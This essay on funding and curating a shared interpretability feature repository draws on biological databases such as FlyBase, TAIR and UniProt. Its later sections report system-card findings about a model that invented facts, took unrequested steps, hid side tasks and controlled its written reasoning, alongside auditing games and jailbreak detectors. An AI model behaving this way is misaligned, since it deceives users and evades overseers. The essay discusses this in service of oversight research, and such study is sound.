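Two other methods give credit for smaller pieces of work. The journal *microPublication Biology* publishes peer-reviewed articles with a single figure, including negative results and repeats of earlier experiments. Authors have published 53 of these articles on fission yeast since 2021, and PomBase's curators help with the editing. A nanopublication is a single machine-readable statement, such as that a mutation changes a certain protein, with its evidence and author attached. Masseroli and colleagues hoped that scientists would cite these statements individually, but few hiring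 committees would probably read a list of them.

Professional curation is a small field with its own learned society. Emily Bowler-Barnett, a senior curator at UniProt with a PhD in proteomics, told Stroe (2026), in *We are EMBL*, that she reads papers, manages data pipelines, teaches users and writes documentation. She finds that AI makes curators more efficient, but thinks it can't yet match their "nose" for what is relevant. Karp found that some biologists with PhDs never became good curators even after long training, which is a reason to doubt that interpretability engineers could curate well as a side duty.

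### Neuronpedia's game

Neuronpedia began by inviting the public to label neurons. In 2023 it was a role-playing game in which players read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a label for it. In another mode, they checked other people's labels and earned "bones", which they could spend on hats for their character or its pet. Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, wanted to help safety researchers and interest the public in their work.

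Players wrote more than 3,000 labels during the trial period, and over half of these scored higher than GPT-4's labels for the same neurons. The scores came from OpenAI's automated method, which often failed to account for context. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, as in "black cat", a player who accurately included that condition in the label might score lower than one who wrote only "the word 'cat'".

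A deeper problem with the game was that players couldn't be sure of finding an answer for a neuron, as they could for a word puzzle. Lin could have generated thousands of easy puzzles to keep people playing, but researchers would have learned little from them. Three thousand labels was also a small number compared with the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small, the game's main model, and by early 2024 researchers were producing dictionaries with more than 20,000 features for a single layer of it.

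Lin's first grant had lasted three months. With a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, he and the researcher Joseph Bloom refocused the site on researchers who worked with sparse autoencoders and needed pages for their features, a way to test those features on new text, and someone to host it all. Automated labelling replaced most of the players' work.

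Neuronpedia's feature pages still have the votes and comments from the first version. The site also still offers its millions of neurons "with explanations from community researchers", although people can have written only a tiny fraction of that many labels. It mostly credits whoever made a dictionary, through its list of named research releases. The identifier for feature 0 in the first layer of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, "gpt2-small/0-res-jb/0", even includes his initials. Someone who corrects a hundred labels in that dictionary gets no comparable recognition.

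Neuronpedia also lacks a professional who checks submissions. It describes its role as doing "everything else" so that researchers can do research, and lists visualisations, tooling, sharing, scaling and hosting, but not curation.

### What to ask the author of an interpretability paper

Authors of interpretability papers often examine a few features far more closely than anyone else will, and may notice, as Haldar and colleagues did, that the stored labels fit poorly. A short form could put that kind of knowledge where the next user of the feature would see it:

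1. Software scans new preprints and blog posts for links to features or for their identifiers.
2. Within a few days, a named curator e-mails the first author about the features that matter most to the paper, four at most.
3. A page shows each feature's stored label, some activating passages, and a draft of what the paper claims about it.
4. The author corrects the draft, says which test supports it, and supplies one prompt and setting that show the effect.
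5. If the model is open, a program repeats the test. A person looks at the cases where the result differs.

For Lin's Dallas experiment, the draft might state that suppressing the Texas features changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Albany". The author would need a minute or two to confirm this, and a program could rerun the prompt almost immediately. PomBase curators can't rerun an experiment that quickly to check a form, because they would have to regrow the yeast strain.

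The automatic test doesn't fully resolve Karp's worry about authors who repeat their own mistakes. An author who has misread a feature will probably choose a prompt that suits the misreading. The program should therefore also run some new prompts, and the entry should show which prompts the author picked.

PomBase's experience is encouraging because interpretability researchers are few and mostly know one another's work. But fission yeast researchers had relied on their database for years before the curators asked them for help. A repository could test how its own users respond by writing to a random half of authors in the first week and to the rest three months later. That would also give better evidence about timing than any of the biological databases has.

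### Recording work by AI agents

Some authors will hand the form to an AI agent, and agents will also submit unsolicited corrections. Agents remove the shortage of volunteers, but somebody still has to check what they send. At PomBase, a round of reminders already brings in as many papers as the curators can check. Its curators plan to use AI to extract data from papers, and Carme and colleagues say that a curator will review all the extracted data before it enters the database. UniProt's team is considering having a language model draft the annotations and the paper's authors review them.

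A feature repository will receive more submissions than people can read. It could automatically accept an agent's measurement if a program gets the same result, and hold back interpretations until a person or a different model has tested them. Agents running the same model should together count as one reviewer.

Each submission should record the model, its instructions, the ORCID of the person who ran the agent, and whether that person read the result before sending it. Otherwise, submissions would come to be marked "checked by the author" when only the author's agent had confirmed them.

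Agents don't need credit, but the people who run them will want it, and anyone can now produce ten thousand labels overnight. If a repository ranks contributors by how many labels they submit, it will encourage mass submission. It would do better to count the entries that passed an independent test or that another researcher used.

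## Who pays for a shared database, and what happens when the money stops?

Governments pay for most long-lived biological databases, usually through grants that last three to five years. When a grant ends, the website may stay up for years after the curators have left. A few databases have survived by charging their users, which kept the curators at work but restricted some of the data to people who could pay.

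### How long databases last

In the winter of 2016–17, Imker tested the web addresses of the databases described in *Nucleic Acids Research* for the 2018 census. Among databases that had first appeared in the journal since 2001, availability fell by 3.8% for each year of age. Of the databases from 1991 to 2001, 105 (39.5%) were still reachable. The journal tries to accept only databases that will last, so other databases probably do worse.

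When Imker checked the 105 surviving databases again in March 2018, twelve had closed or no longer worked properly, even though losses had seemed to level off among those that had lasted fifteen years.

Other counts are at least as bad. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which 62.3% of 326 databases listed in 1997 were dead 18 years later. The survivors tended to have long-term funding from an institution or directly from a government, while the dead and dying ones had mostly depended on grants.

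Being useful helps a database survive, but doesn't guarantee it. In Imker's census, 80% of the most-cited group of databases were still online, against 44% of the least-cited group. Some of that difference may arise because databases that stay online have longer to collect citations. BIND, a database of protein interactions, held about 200,000 interactions when its nearest rival had about 60,000. It still failed, and an editorial about it, *In it for the long haul*, blamed the chronic lack of long-term funding for databases.

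*Who Bears the Burden of Long-Lived Molecular Biology Databases?* (Imker, 2020) used acknowledgements in papers to study who had funded 67 databases that had lasted more than 15 years. Of the 63 that named any funder, 24 (38%) named only one and 34 (54%) named only governments. Four had no government funding. The NIH supported 29 of the 63, more than twice as many as any other funder, and those 29 would be in trouble if it stopped paying. The study did not include defunct databases, so it can't show whether having several funders helps a database survive.

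### Why it is easier to start a database than to keep one

Most research grants reward new ideas, which favors teams proposing a new database over those trying to keep an old one accurate for another five years. Teams maintaining old databases have to compete with research projects, some of which couldn't go ahead without those databases. Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018) point out in *Funding knowledgebases* that, as a result, managers of old databases add new features to look innovative, and these features then cost money to maintain.

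Most of the cost of running a database is salaries. UniProt's income was about €15 million a year when Gabella and colleagues wrote, and more than 90% of it went to staff. A database can't save much by buying cheaper servers, so funding cuts soon reduce curation. Curators also take about a year to train, so a gap between grants can do damage that lasts well after the money returns.

Swiss-Prot nearly closed in 1996 for this reason. Around 1994, Swiss officials decided that money meant for national projects should not support an international database, and told Swiss-Prot's founder, Amos Bairoch, to apply to the European Union. The EU's scientific experts liked the application, but officials above them rejected it. According to Bairoch's public appeal on Expasy, *SWISS-PROT should have been 10 years old in July 1996* (1996), the officials thought the money was only for new developments and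 didn't realise that the existing work would stop without it. They did fund other projects that depended on Swiss-Prot. The Swiss government had set aside its share but couldn't release it until the EU approved the project.

Bairoch had enough money for two more months of salaries and announced that Swiss-Prot would disappear on 30 June. Two pharmaceutical companies were interested in taking it over. *Bioinformatics on a national scale* (Baillie Gerritsen, Palagi and Durinx, 2017) recounts that more than 2,500 messages of support arrived, some from Nobel laureates. By December, Bairoch was close to securing Swiss public money for three more years. Even with this response, which few databases could count on, Swiss-Prot had gained only enough time to look for more permanent funding.

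### Three databases that began to charge

Swiss-Prot charged companies but not academics. In March 1998, Bairoch and four colleagues founded the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which could receive government money for about half of the database's costs. A new company, GeneBio, sold licences to commercial users to cover the rest. The fees ranged from about €2,500 for a start-up to €90,000 for the largest companies.

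The managers set no passwords and told companies in their announcement, SWISS-PROT (1998), that the system would rely on trust. But universities and firms that redistributed the database had to register and hand over their access logs so that GeneBio could see which companies hadn't paid. Entries now carried a copyright notice, and anyone who wanted to include them in another database needed permission.

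Gabella and colleagues report that licence income greatly exceeded the Swiss government's share, but don't give a total. The staff grew to about 80 people by 2004. By then everyone could use the database freely again, because the NIH had decided to pay for a single world protein database. It gave $15 million over three years to combine Swiss-Prot with two other databases as UniProt, on condition that access was free (announced in NHGRI's *Funding for Global Protein Database Will Create One Reliable Resource*, 2002).

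The 1998 announcement also explained why archives such as GenBank shouldn't charge for access. Scientists had deposited their own data there for public use, so nobody else had a right to sell it. Swiss-Prot's managers, by contrast, were selling their curators' work. A feature repository would contain both donated data and curators' work, and by the same reasoning, it would be hard to justify charging for a dictionary that somebody else had trained and donated.

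KEGG, the Japanese database of metabolic pathways, began charging academics a subscription to download the whole database in July 2011. It had run entirely on grants for 16 years, but its main source of money closed that year, as its founder, Minoru Kanehisa, was nearing mandatory retirement. Kanehisa kept the website free. Companies already paid for licences, and the new academic subscription cost $2,000 to $5,000, according to chem-bla-ics' *The KEGG subscription model* (2011).

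The notices collected in *KEGG as a self-sustaining database* (Kanehisa, 2022) give the proportions of funding but not the amounts. A new public grant covered about a third of the costs in 2014, but by 2017 public money covered only a tenth. Users paid nearly all the rest. Visits to the free website more than doubled in the first three years. A biologist could still look up a pathway for free, but a programmer who wanted to analyse every pathway at once had to pay a few thousand dollars. In October 2024, the full download was still available only to subscribers.

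TAIR, the database for the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, charged for new data. In 2009 its staff learned that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) would cut its grant by a quarter each year and end it in 2013. The four remaining employees set up a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and asked universities, countries, companies and individuals to subscribe. Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, close to TAIR's starting budget in 1999.

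TAIR's subscribers see new annotations at once, and everyone else can download most of them a year later. Occasional users get some free pages, and the poorest countries get free access. Reiser and colleagues compared use in matching periods of 2013 and 2015, before and after the switch to subscriptions. Visits fell by only about 2%, and people looked at more pages per visit. The number of researchers who sent in annotations rose from 97 to 123 a year. These figures don't count people who would have started using TAIR if it were free.

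The arrangement has lasted, and *Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026) reports that TAIR had 220 institutional and 517 individual subscribers by August 2025. Institutions provided 61% of subscription income in 2024 and companies only 10%, according to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*. But TAIR's curators still add papers more slowly than they did when NSF funding was at its peak.

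TAIR's staff first asked companies for voluntary sponsorship, and concluded that voluntary payments always bring in less than compulsory ones. Swiss-Prot's managers found that companies preferred a compulsory licence, because an employee can justify a fee in the annual budget more easily than a donation.

Subscriptions would probably work less well if every database adopted them. TAIR had about 60,000 users a month and no real competitor for its curated data. Gabella and colleagues expect that a laboratory billed by each of the many databases it uses would drop some of them.

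### What happened to FlyBase

FlyBase had the opposite arrangement, with free access for everyone and roughly 90% of its money coming from one grant. The NIH's genome institute had funded FlyBase through Harvard since 1992. The grant was worth about $2 million a year and paid about 16 people at Harvard, Cambridge, Indiana and New Mexico. Its latest renewal was meant to run until January 2029.

In May 2025 the US government cancelled Harvard's federal grants, including the one that funded the fruit fly database FlyBase, in a dispute unrelated to the database. The FlyBase teams at other universities lost their funding too, because they were paid out of Harvard's grant. FlyBase had begun collecting voluntary fees from users a few years earlier, which might have served as a reserve. But Harvard had recorded the fees as income on the grant, so the government's decision froze them as well, as The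 Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations* reported.

Harvard paid the salaries for a few months and then refused to continue. All eight FlyBase employees there lost their jobs between August and mid-October. The Cambridge team secured one to two years of funding from European fly researchers, the Wellcome Trust and its own university, and the Indiana team secured one year. In a letter to users, FlyBase (2025) warned that the remaining funds would keep the website online for about a year.

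By the autumn the US teams' emergency appeal had raised about $150,000, and a donor who had read about the layoffs made a large gift, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. The $150,000 was less than a tenth of what the grant had paid each year. In September a federal judge ruled that the cancellation of Harvard's funding had been unconstitutional.

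By March 2026 the US teams had their federal money back, but the NIH had ended its payments to Cambridge, whose curators did most of the work of adding new data. FlyBase (2026) warned that without yearly contributions the database would be "frozen" and become steadily less useful. The Cambridge team now asks each laboratory for $250 (or £200 or €200) a year per fly researcher. FlyBase published a new release in June, but the team was still asking for contributions in July.

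If the Cambridge team needed $500,000 a year (an invented figure), two thousand researchers would have to pay the requested contribution in full every year for a resource they can use for free. The contribution is modest for any one laboratory, but TAIR's experience with sponsorship suggests that many will leave paying to others.

FlyBase plans to merge by 2028 into the Alliance of Genome Resources, which is combining the databases for several model organisms. One shared website should cost less than six or seven separate ones, and work on a common system had begun long before the crisis. The merger doesn't remove the main risk, though, because the same NIH institute pays for the Alliance. Moving the data also requires staff, and at the worst point in 2025, the team hoped to raise enough to keep two or three full-time people just for the transfer.

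The cuts affected other databases too. Imker (2025), in *Sustainability during instability*, interviewed the people behind nine long-standing databases that had received US federal money. Some of the databases had already lost support. People at others said that the uncertainty was taking up their energy, and that more databases were now competing for the same alternative funds.

### Paying for databases as infrastructure

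Gabella and colleagues compared twelve ways of funding a database and favoured one that nobody had tried in the life sciences. Each research funder would set aside a fixed percentage of its grants for databases, funding them as infrastructure without repeatedly asking whether they are innovative. The researchers calculated that five large funders could cover UniProt with about 0.1% of their spending on life sciences, and all the world's core biological databases with less than 1%.

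The difficulty is dividing the costs among funders. If each funder paid the same percentage of its spending, the NIH would cover more than three-quarters of UniProt's costs because it spends so much more than the others. Gabella and colleagues therefore also considered fixed shares for small, medium and large funders, which would lower the NIH's share to 49%. After the events of 2025, relying on the NIH for even 49% looks risky.

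The Global Biodata Coalition, a group of research funders, is trying to set up something like this. Its scientific head, Cochrane, complains in *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* that many of the most heavily used databases still depend on short grants from a few funders. The coalition planned pilot projects for 2026 to test different funding models with real databases, and has a €5 million EU grant for its own work.

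Meanwhile the EU has started to pay for some databases directly. In October 2026 the European Commission announced €57 million for three of them, according to *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* (Allueva y Álava, 2026). UniProt will get €30 million, GENCODE, which annotates the human and mouse genomes, €19 million, and Europe PMC, a collection of biomedical papers, €8 million. UniProt's grant would cover about two years of its full costs at the 2018 rate. The grants are a change of policy, since earlier EU support for Swiss-Prot ended in 2009, but they will run out too.

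### Who pays for interpretability infrastructure

Interpretability's shared tools depend on even shorter funding commitments. Neuronpedia's first two grants covered three months and a year. The site has since listed other supporters, including Anthropic and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. These two are not fully independent, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of the grant-maker's main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. FlyBase's frozen fees show why it is worth checking whether one event could stop two sources of income at once.

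Much of Neuronpedia's support never passes through its accounts. When Google DeepMind trains a suite of dictionaries and gives it away, the company covers the largest expense itself. Gifts like this and Anthropic's help with circuit tracing are generous, but each company decides what to give and when to stop.

NDIF, the remote-access project, is the main example of public funding. In 2024 the NSF announced a $9 million grant for the project, which Northeastern University leads. The grant is large for interpretability and gives NDIF some independence from AI companies. But the NSF also phased out TAIR's grant, and NDIF is the same kind of service, one that becomes less novel each year as more people rely on it.

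Companies have also built and run their own atlases. In April 2020, OpenAI opened Microscope, a site with images of what activates the neurons in eight vision models it called "model organisms". Articles from that period about circuits link to individual neurons on the site, and those links will work only as long as OpenAI chooses to run it.

A company can close an atlas even when it has the money to keep it open. Goodfire raised $50 million from investors in April 2025 but had retired its interface for Llama 3 by February 2026. Companies can lose interest in an old model or need their engineers for other work.

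### What a feature repository costs

Storing the data is cheap. At a typical cloud storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping Neuronpedia's five terabytes costs about $100 a month. A searchable database on fast disks costs several times as much, which is still little. Producing the data can be far more expensive. At the same price, the 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month, although most of that data doesn't need to be kept once the dictionaries exist.

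Live experiments cost more to host than stored feature pages. A reader can view a stored page without running the model, but steering a feature or making a new attribution graph requires a server with the model loaded. One data-centre graphics processor at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year if it is always on. A small model fits on one processor, but a very large open model may need eight, which would cost about $210,000 a year however few people used it.

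Staff probably cost most of all. Here is an invented budget for a modest repository, with the salaries including overheads:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Three engineers and one curator, at $200,000 each | $800,000 |
| Ten graphics processors, always on | $263,000 |
| Storage and web hosting | $10,000 |
| Total | $1,073,000 |

Staff account for about three-quarters of this budget, compared with more than nine-tenths of UniProt's. The difference comes from the live models, which have no equivalent in a protein database and also make heavy use more of a problem. TAIR's staff found that bots collecting data for AI companies slowed the site for real users, and had to block many of the bots. An AI agent that runs thousands of steering experiments is more expensive to serve than a bot that reads stored pages, because it takes up rented graphics processors rather than a little of a web server's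 time.

One solution would be to charge for live experiments and keep the stored data free. Gabella and colleagues describe a model in which anyone can access the data and users pay only for the computing power they need. They thought it suited few databases, because most need little computing, but a feature repository is an exception. TAIR already meters individual users in a similar way. Each registered researcher gets 50 free units a year, and viewing a page uses one unit while a file of recent data uses 25. A repository could give every researcher a free allowance of experiments and bill companies or heavy users for more.

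Charging for the data itself would work badly. A company that didn't want to pay Neuronpedia could run its own copy. The field is also small. If the hypothetical budget above had to come from 1,000 regular users, each would owe more than $1,000 a year. Outsiders who want to check a laboratory's claims about its model would be among those who couldn't afford that.

### Depending on the laboratories

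According to UKRI's *Why is infrastructure important?*, private companies provide about 4% of the funding for EMBL-EBI, the European institute that helps run UniProt. A drug company that disliked a protein's entry would therefore have little financial power to get it changed. Interpretability repositories depend far more on AI companies, which also make the models the entries describe.

No company is publicly known to have used its support to influence what Neuronpedia shows. The risk would grow if repositories began to hold tested claims about, say, deception in a particular company's model. Staff who knew the company paid a third of their salaries might delay publishing such an entry without being asked. A company could also avoid such entries by releasing dictionaries only for models it isn't worried about.

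The Structural Genomics Consortium offers a partial precedent for taking company money safely. Public bodies, charities and drug companies jointly fund laboratories that solve protein structures. The funders choose the proteins, but the companies see the results no earlier than anyone else. An interpretability repository could adopt the same rule on access, but it would do better not to let funders choose what it covers. It could also charge AI laboratories for hosting and testing their releases, since fees are steadier than donations and feel less like a favour.

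Each source of money has its own weakness, and some of these are fairly easy to reduce:

| Source | Main risk | A partial protection |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable grants | The funder changes its priorities after a year or two | Several grants that end in different years |
| Government grants | A budget cut or political dispute ends the money suddenly | A separate grant for each country's team, so that they don't all fail together |
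| AI laboratories | Staff avoid entries that would embarrass a funder | A limit on any one company's share, and an outside board that decides disputes |
| Company-run atlas | The company retires the site | A complete public download from the first day |
| Fees for live experiments | Income falls when a popular model goes out of fashion | A reserve that covers several months of salaries |

A repository should also prepare for a time when none of these is enough. Neuronpedia is better placed than FlyBase in one respect, because its code and public data are already available and another group could take them over. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing five terabytes for twenty years would cost about $24,000. TAIR keeps a second copy of its free releases on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, and a feature repository could do the same with its entries, identifiers and test results.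 It would need to set aside enough money to pay one engineer to make the final copy and redirect the old links.

The live experiments and corrections would stop at once. Without updates, FlyBase would fall behind because biologists keep publishing new results about the same fly. A feature repository would stay fairly accurate about the models it covered, but within a year or two most researchers would have moved on to others.

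## Would a shared repository make alignment research grow and make it more trustworthy?

A shared repository would probably bring more people into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It would also make findings about open models easier to check. But it would do little on its own to make a company's safety claims about a closed model believable. The most hopeful precedent is the Protein Data Bank, which supplied the protein structures used to train AlphaFold, one of the best-known successes of AI in science.

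### How an archive and a contest led to AlphaFold

In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Biologists had been working on the problem for about fifty years. Two of the program's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank and on large public collections of protein sequences. The sequences helped because evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape in them. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other, and a program can detect such pairs by comparing thousands of related sequences.

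The blind test was the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that the biologist John Moult and colleagues have run every two years since 1994. A round works like this:

1. Laboratories that have just solved a protein's structure, or soon will, give the organisers its amino-acid sequence and keep the structure secret.
2. The organisers publish the sequence. Automatic servers have about three days to respond, and other teams have about three weeks.
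3. Each team submits predicted coordinates for the protein's atoms.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structure, without knowing which team made which prediction.

For the main score, the assessors lay the prediction over the real structure as closely as possible and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ is the percentage within 2, and so on. For example, percentages of 40, 60, 80 and 100 would give a score of 70. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins. The best team scored about 40 on such proteins in 2016, and the first version of AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018.

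Before CASP, researchers tested their methods on protein structures that were already public, and some announced that they had more or less solved structure prediction. A team that keeps adjusting a program until it does well on known answers may unintentionally end up with one that works only on those answers. Many methods did much worse once CASP hid the answers.

Hiding the answers also made AlphaFold's success easy to believe. Andrei Lupas, one of the 2020 assessors, had failed for ten years to work out a protein's structure from his group's X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, the group did it in half an hour.

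The Protein Data Bank was almost fifty years old when AlphaFold succeeded, and that breakthrough also needed better machine learning and a company willing to pay for it. Most databases never lead to anything comparable. Still, nobody could have trained AlphaFold if crystallographers had not shared their coordinates.

### What stored data are worth

The Protein Data Bank's managers have estimated that determining a structure costs around $100,000. The archive holds more than 200,000 structures, so replacing it at that rate would cost over $20 billion. Its American branch has run on less than $10 million a year. Replacement cost overstates the archive's value, because nobody would pay to determine every obscure structure again.

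Neil Beagrie and John Houghton used a different method in 2016 for the European institute EMBL-EBI. They surveyed users and estimated that its services saved researchers time worth at least £1 billion a year and cost £47 million a year to run. The estimate is rough because users had to guess how long their work would have taken without the data, but the savings would exceed the running cost unless the estimate were about twenty times too high.

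Counts of reuse are more modest. In 2013, Heather Piwowar and Todd Vision examined 10,555 papers on gene activity and found that those with public data sets received about 9% more citations than similar papers without them. By a conservative count, other researchers had reused at least 20% of the data sets deposited between 2003 and 2007.

Replacement cost is a weaker argument for a shared repository in interpretability, since anyone can train another dictionary for a small open model. The repository's value would depend more on content that takes human judgement or many experiments to produce, such as tested claims and records of what failed.

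### Popular genes and popular models

Databases can also keep researchers working on what they already know. In March 2022, ten organisms accounted for about 85% of the Gene Ontology annotations based on experiments, with humans and mice alone making up 39%. The only bacterium among the ten, *E. coli*, accounted for 2.5%, although bacteria make up a large share of the more than 500,000 sequenced genomes.

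The same thing happens within a species. In 2018, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues showed that they could predict how many papers exist about a human gene from a few of its chemical, physical and biological properties and from what was known about related genes in model organisms. Many of these properties made a gene easy to study with the techniques of the 1980s and 1990s. Junior researchers who worked on little-known genes were much less likely to go on to lead a laboratory.

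This suggests databases didn't cause the imbalance, but they probably reinforce it. A biologist with a list of 300 active genes will tend to follow up the ones that already have annotations. In humans and two well-studied yeasts, the share of proteins with no known biological role has stayed at about 20% for a decade.

Interpretability research is also concentrated on a few models. Liu and Deng, Arora and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used Llama 3.1 8B. Gerasimov and colleagues used GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose used Pythia and Llama 3 8B. These models are free, small enough to run with little compute, and supported by many tools.

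Tools can limit which questions researchers can study, as well as which models. When Lin added attribution graphs for Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model, prompts could be no longer than 64 tokens. Reasoning models can easily write thousands of tokens before they answer.

Some concentration on the same organism or model is useful. Fruit fly researchers made faster progress because they all studied the same fly, and claims about GPT-2 are easy to compare with each other. But fruit flies change little, whereas the models that worry alignment researchers change every few months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that very small models are so different from the leading ones that a researcher may end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

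From 2000 to 2015, the NIH partly addressed this problem by paying laboratories to solve structures of proteins unlike any in the archive. A feature repository could likewise reserve part of its budget for new models nobody has studied yet, even if few users ask for them.

### Internal evidence in system cards

AI developers already use evidence from inside their models to judge whether the models are safe, and they publish it in system cards, the long testing reports released with new models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had experimented with sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

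In April, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model and also examined the model's internals. The online summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

By June Anthropic relied more on probes, simple classifiers that each detect one property in a model's activations. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers trained probes for concerns they had chosen in advance, including dishonesty and awareness of being tested. They ran the probes on every transcript for most of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. A Claude model grouped and filtered the most suspicious transcripts, and people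 read the worst ones.

A second Claude model then investigated the suspicious cases with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One part of an NLA describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Anthropic cautions that it does "not treat NLA verbalizations as reliable readouts" of what the model is thinking.

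Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out in September and again uses an NLA. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. It found cases in which the model:

- invented something and internally represented it as invented
- took an important step the user hadn't asked for, while representing the user as having approved it
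- apparently decided on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it
- represented a long emotional-support conversation as a graded test, though nobody had mentioned grading

Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and the company's monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning. The analysis was therefore better at explaining known bad behaviour than at ruling out unknown bad behaviour in the released model.

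The company has a good reason to examine Mythos 5.1's internals. It reports that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks unnoticed. If a model can control its written reasoning, people need other evidence.

Outsiders can check only part of this. A public record would help, but some questions need access to the model itself:

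| Anthropic's statement | What the card lets outsiders check | What a public record would add | What needs access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model treated an emotional-support chat as a graded test | Whether the published readouts fit that interpretation | Whether other readouts from the same chat contradict it | Whether suppressing the activation changes the replies |
| Probes covered every transcript for most of post-training | Whether the list of concerns leaves anything out | How often each probe misses known cases or raises false alarms | How the probes perform on new transcripts |
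| None of the patterns is a significant concern | Whether the argument is sound | How reviewers rated the cases they dismissed | What turns up in transcripts that nobody flagged |

A careful reader can criticize the reasoning in a system card without seeing the underlying data, but would need the data to find a mistake in the measurements. For example, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model knew it was being tested. It also objects that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may only show that they share assumptions.

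The type of evidence has also changed quickly. A repository that stored only sparse autoencoder features would already have missed much of the evidence in the June and September cards.

### Benchmarks without an answer key

CASP worked because laboratories could measure the correct protein structures. Interpretability researchers usually have no known correct answer for a model trained in the ordinary way, so their benchmarks use substitutes for one.

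SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues released in 2025, compares sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Some assess how well an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations or how well a language model can label its features. Others test whether the autoencoder helps with practical tasks, such as removing one piece of knowledge from a model without harming the rest. The team tested more than 200 autoencoders and published the results on Neuronpedia. Autoencoders that scored better on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably score better on the practical ones.

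The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, came out the same year and has two tracks. In the first, researchers try to find the parts of a model that carry out a task such as simple arithmetic. In the second, they try to find where the model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark scores both by intervening in the model. On the second track, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary units.

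Researchers can know the correct answers if they build the object they study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. A researcher who saw only the 71% would have greatly overrated them.

Auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a secret goal and other teams try to discover it, are the closest equivalent to CASP. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in 2025, three of four teams found the goal. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or its training data. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the result doesn't show that interpretability tools were essential.

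| Test | Source of the right answer | Hidden from contestants? |
|---|---|---|
| CASP | A laboratory measures the structure | Yes, until the deadline has passed |
| SAEBench | Labelled text and computed scores | No |
| MIB | The effects of interventions, and one model built around a known circuit | Partly, because some test data are private |
| Auditing game | The organisers plant the goal | Yes |

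In an interpretability contest that used open models, contestants could find the answers by experiment, a problem CASP's organisers never faced. If they were asked to predict what happens when a certain feature in Gemma is suppressed, any of them could suppress it and find out. The contest's organisers would have to use behaviour that nobody knows to look for, or a model that contestants can't run.

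A regular contest could build on auditing games. The organisers would take several copies of an open model, plant a different unwanted behaviour in most of them, and leave the rest unchanged so that false alarms counted against a team. One team could only chat with the models. If teams with access to the internals did no better than this team, that would be important evidence that the access had not helped them. But planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself in training, so success in the contest would not prove that a method works on real cases.

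A repository could supply such a contest with models, past submissions and training data. But AlphaFold also depended on good data, in the form of structures that laboratories had measured. A program trained on today's feature labels would learn from text that other programs wrote, much of it wrong. Records of interventions would be better training data.

### Google DeepMind's case against sparse autoencoders

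In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were disguised by tricks that were not in the detector's training data.

The team compared two kinds of detector. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activation by a learned weight, adds the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The other kind does the same with only a few sparse autoencoder features. The team hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better against new tricks.

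The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector with a single feature couldn't learn the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new tricks. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new tricks, which suggests that the autoencoder loses relevant information.

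The features did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do this about as well.

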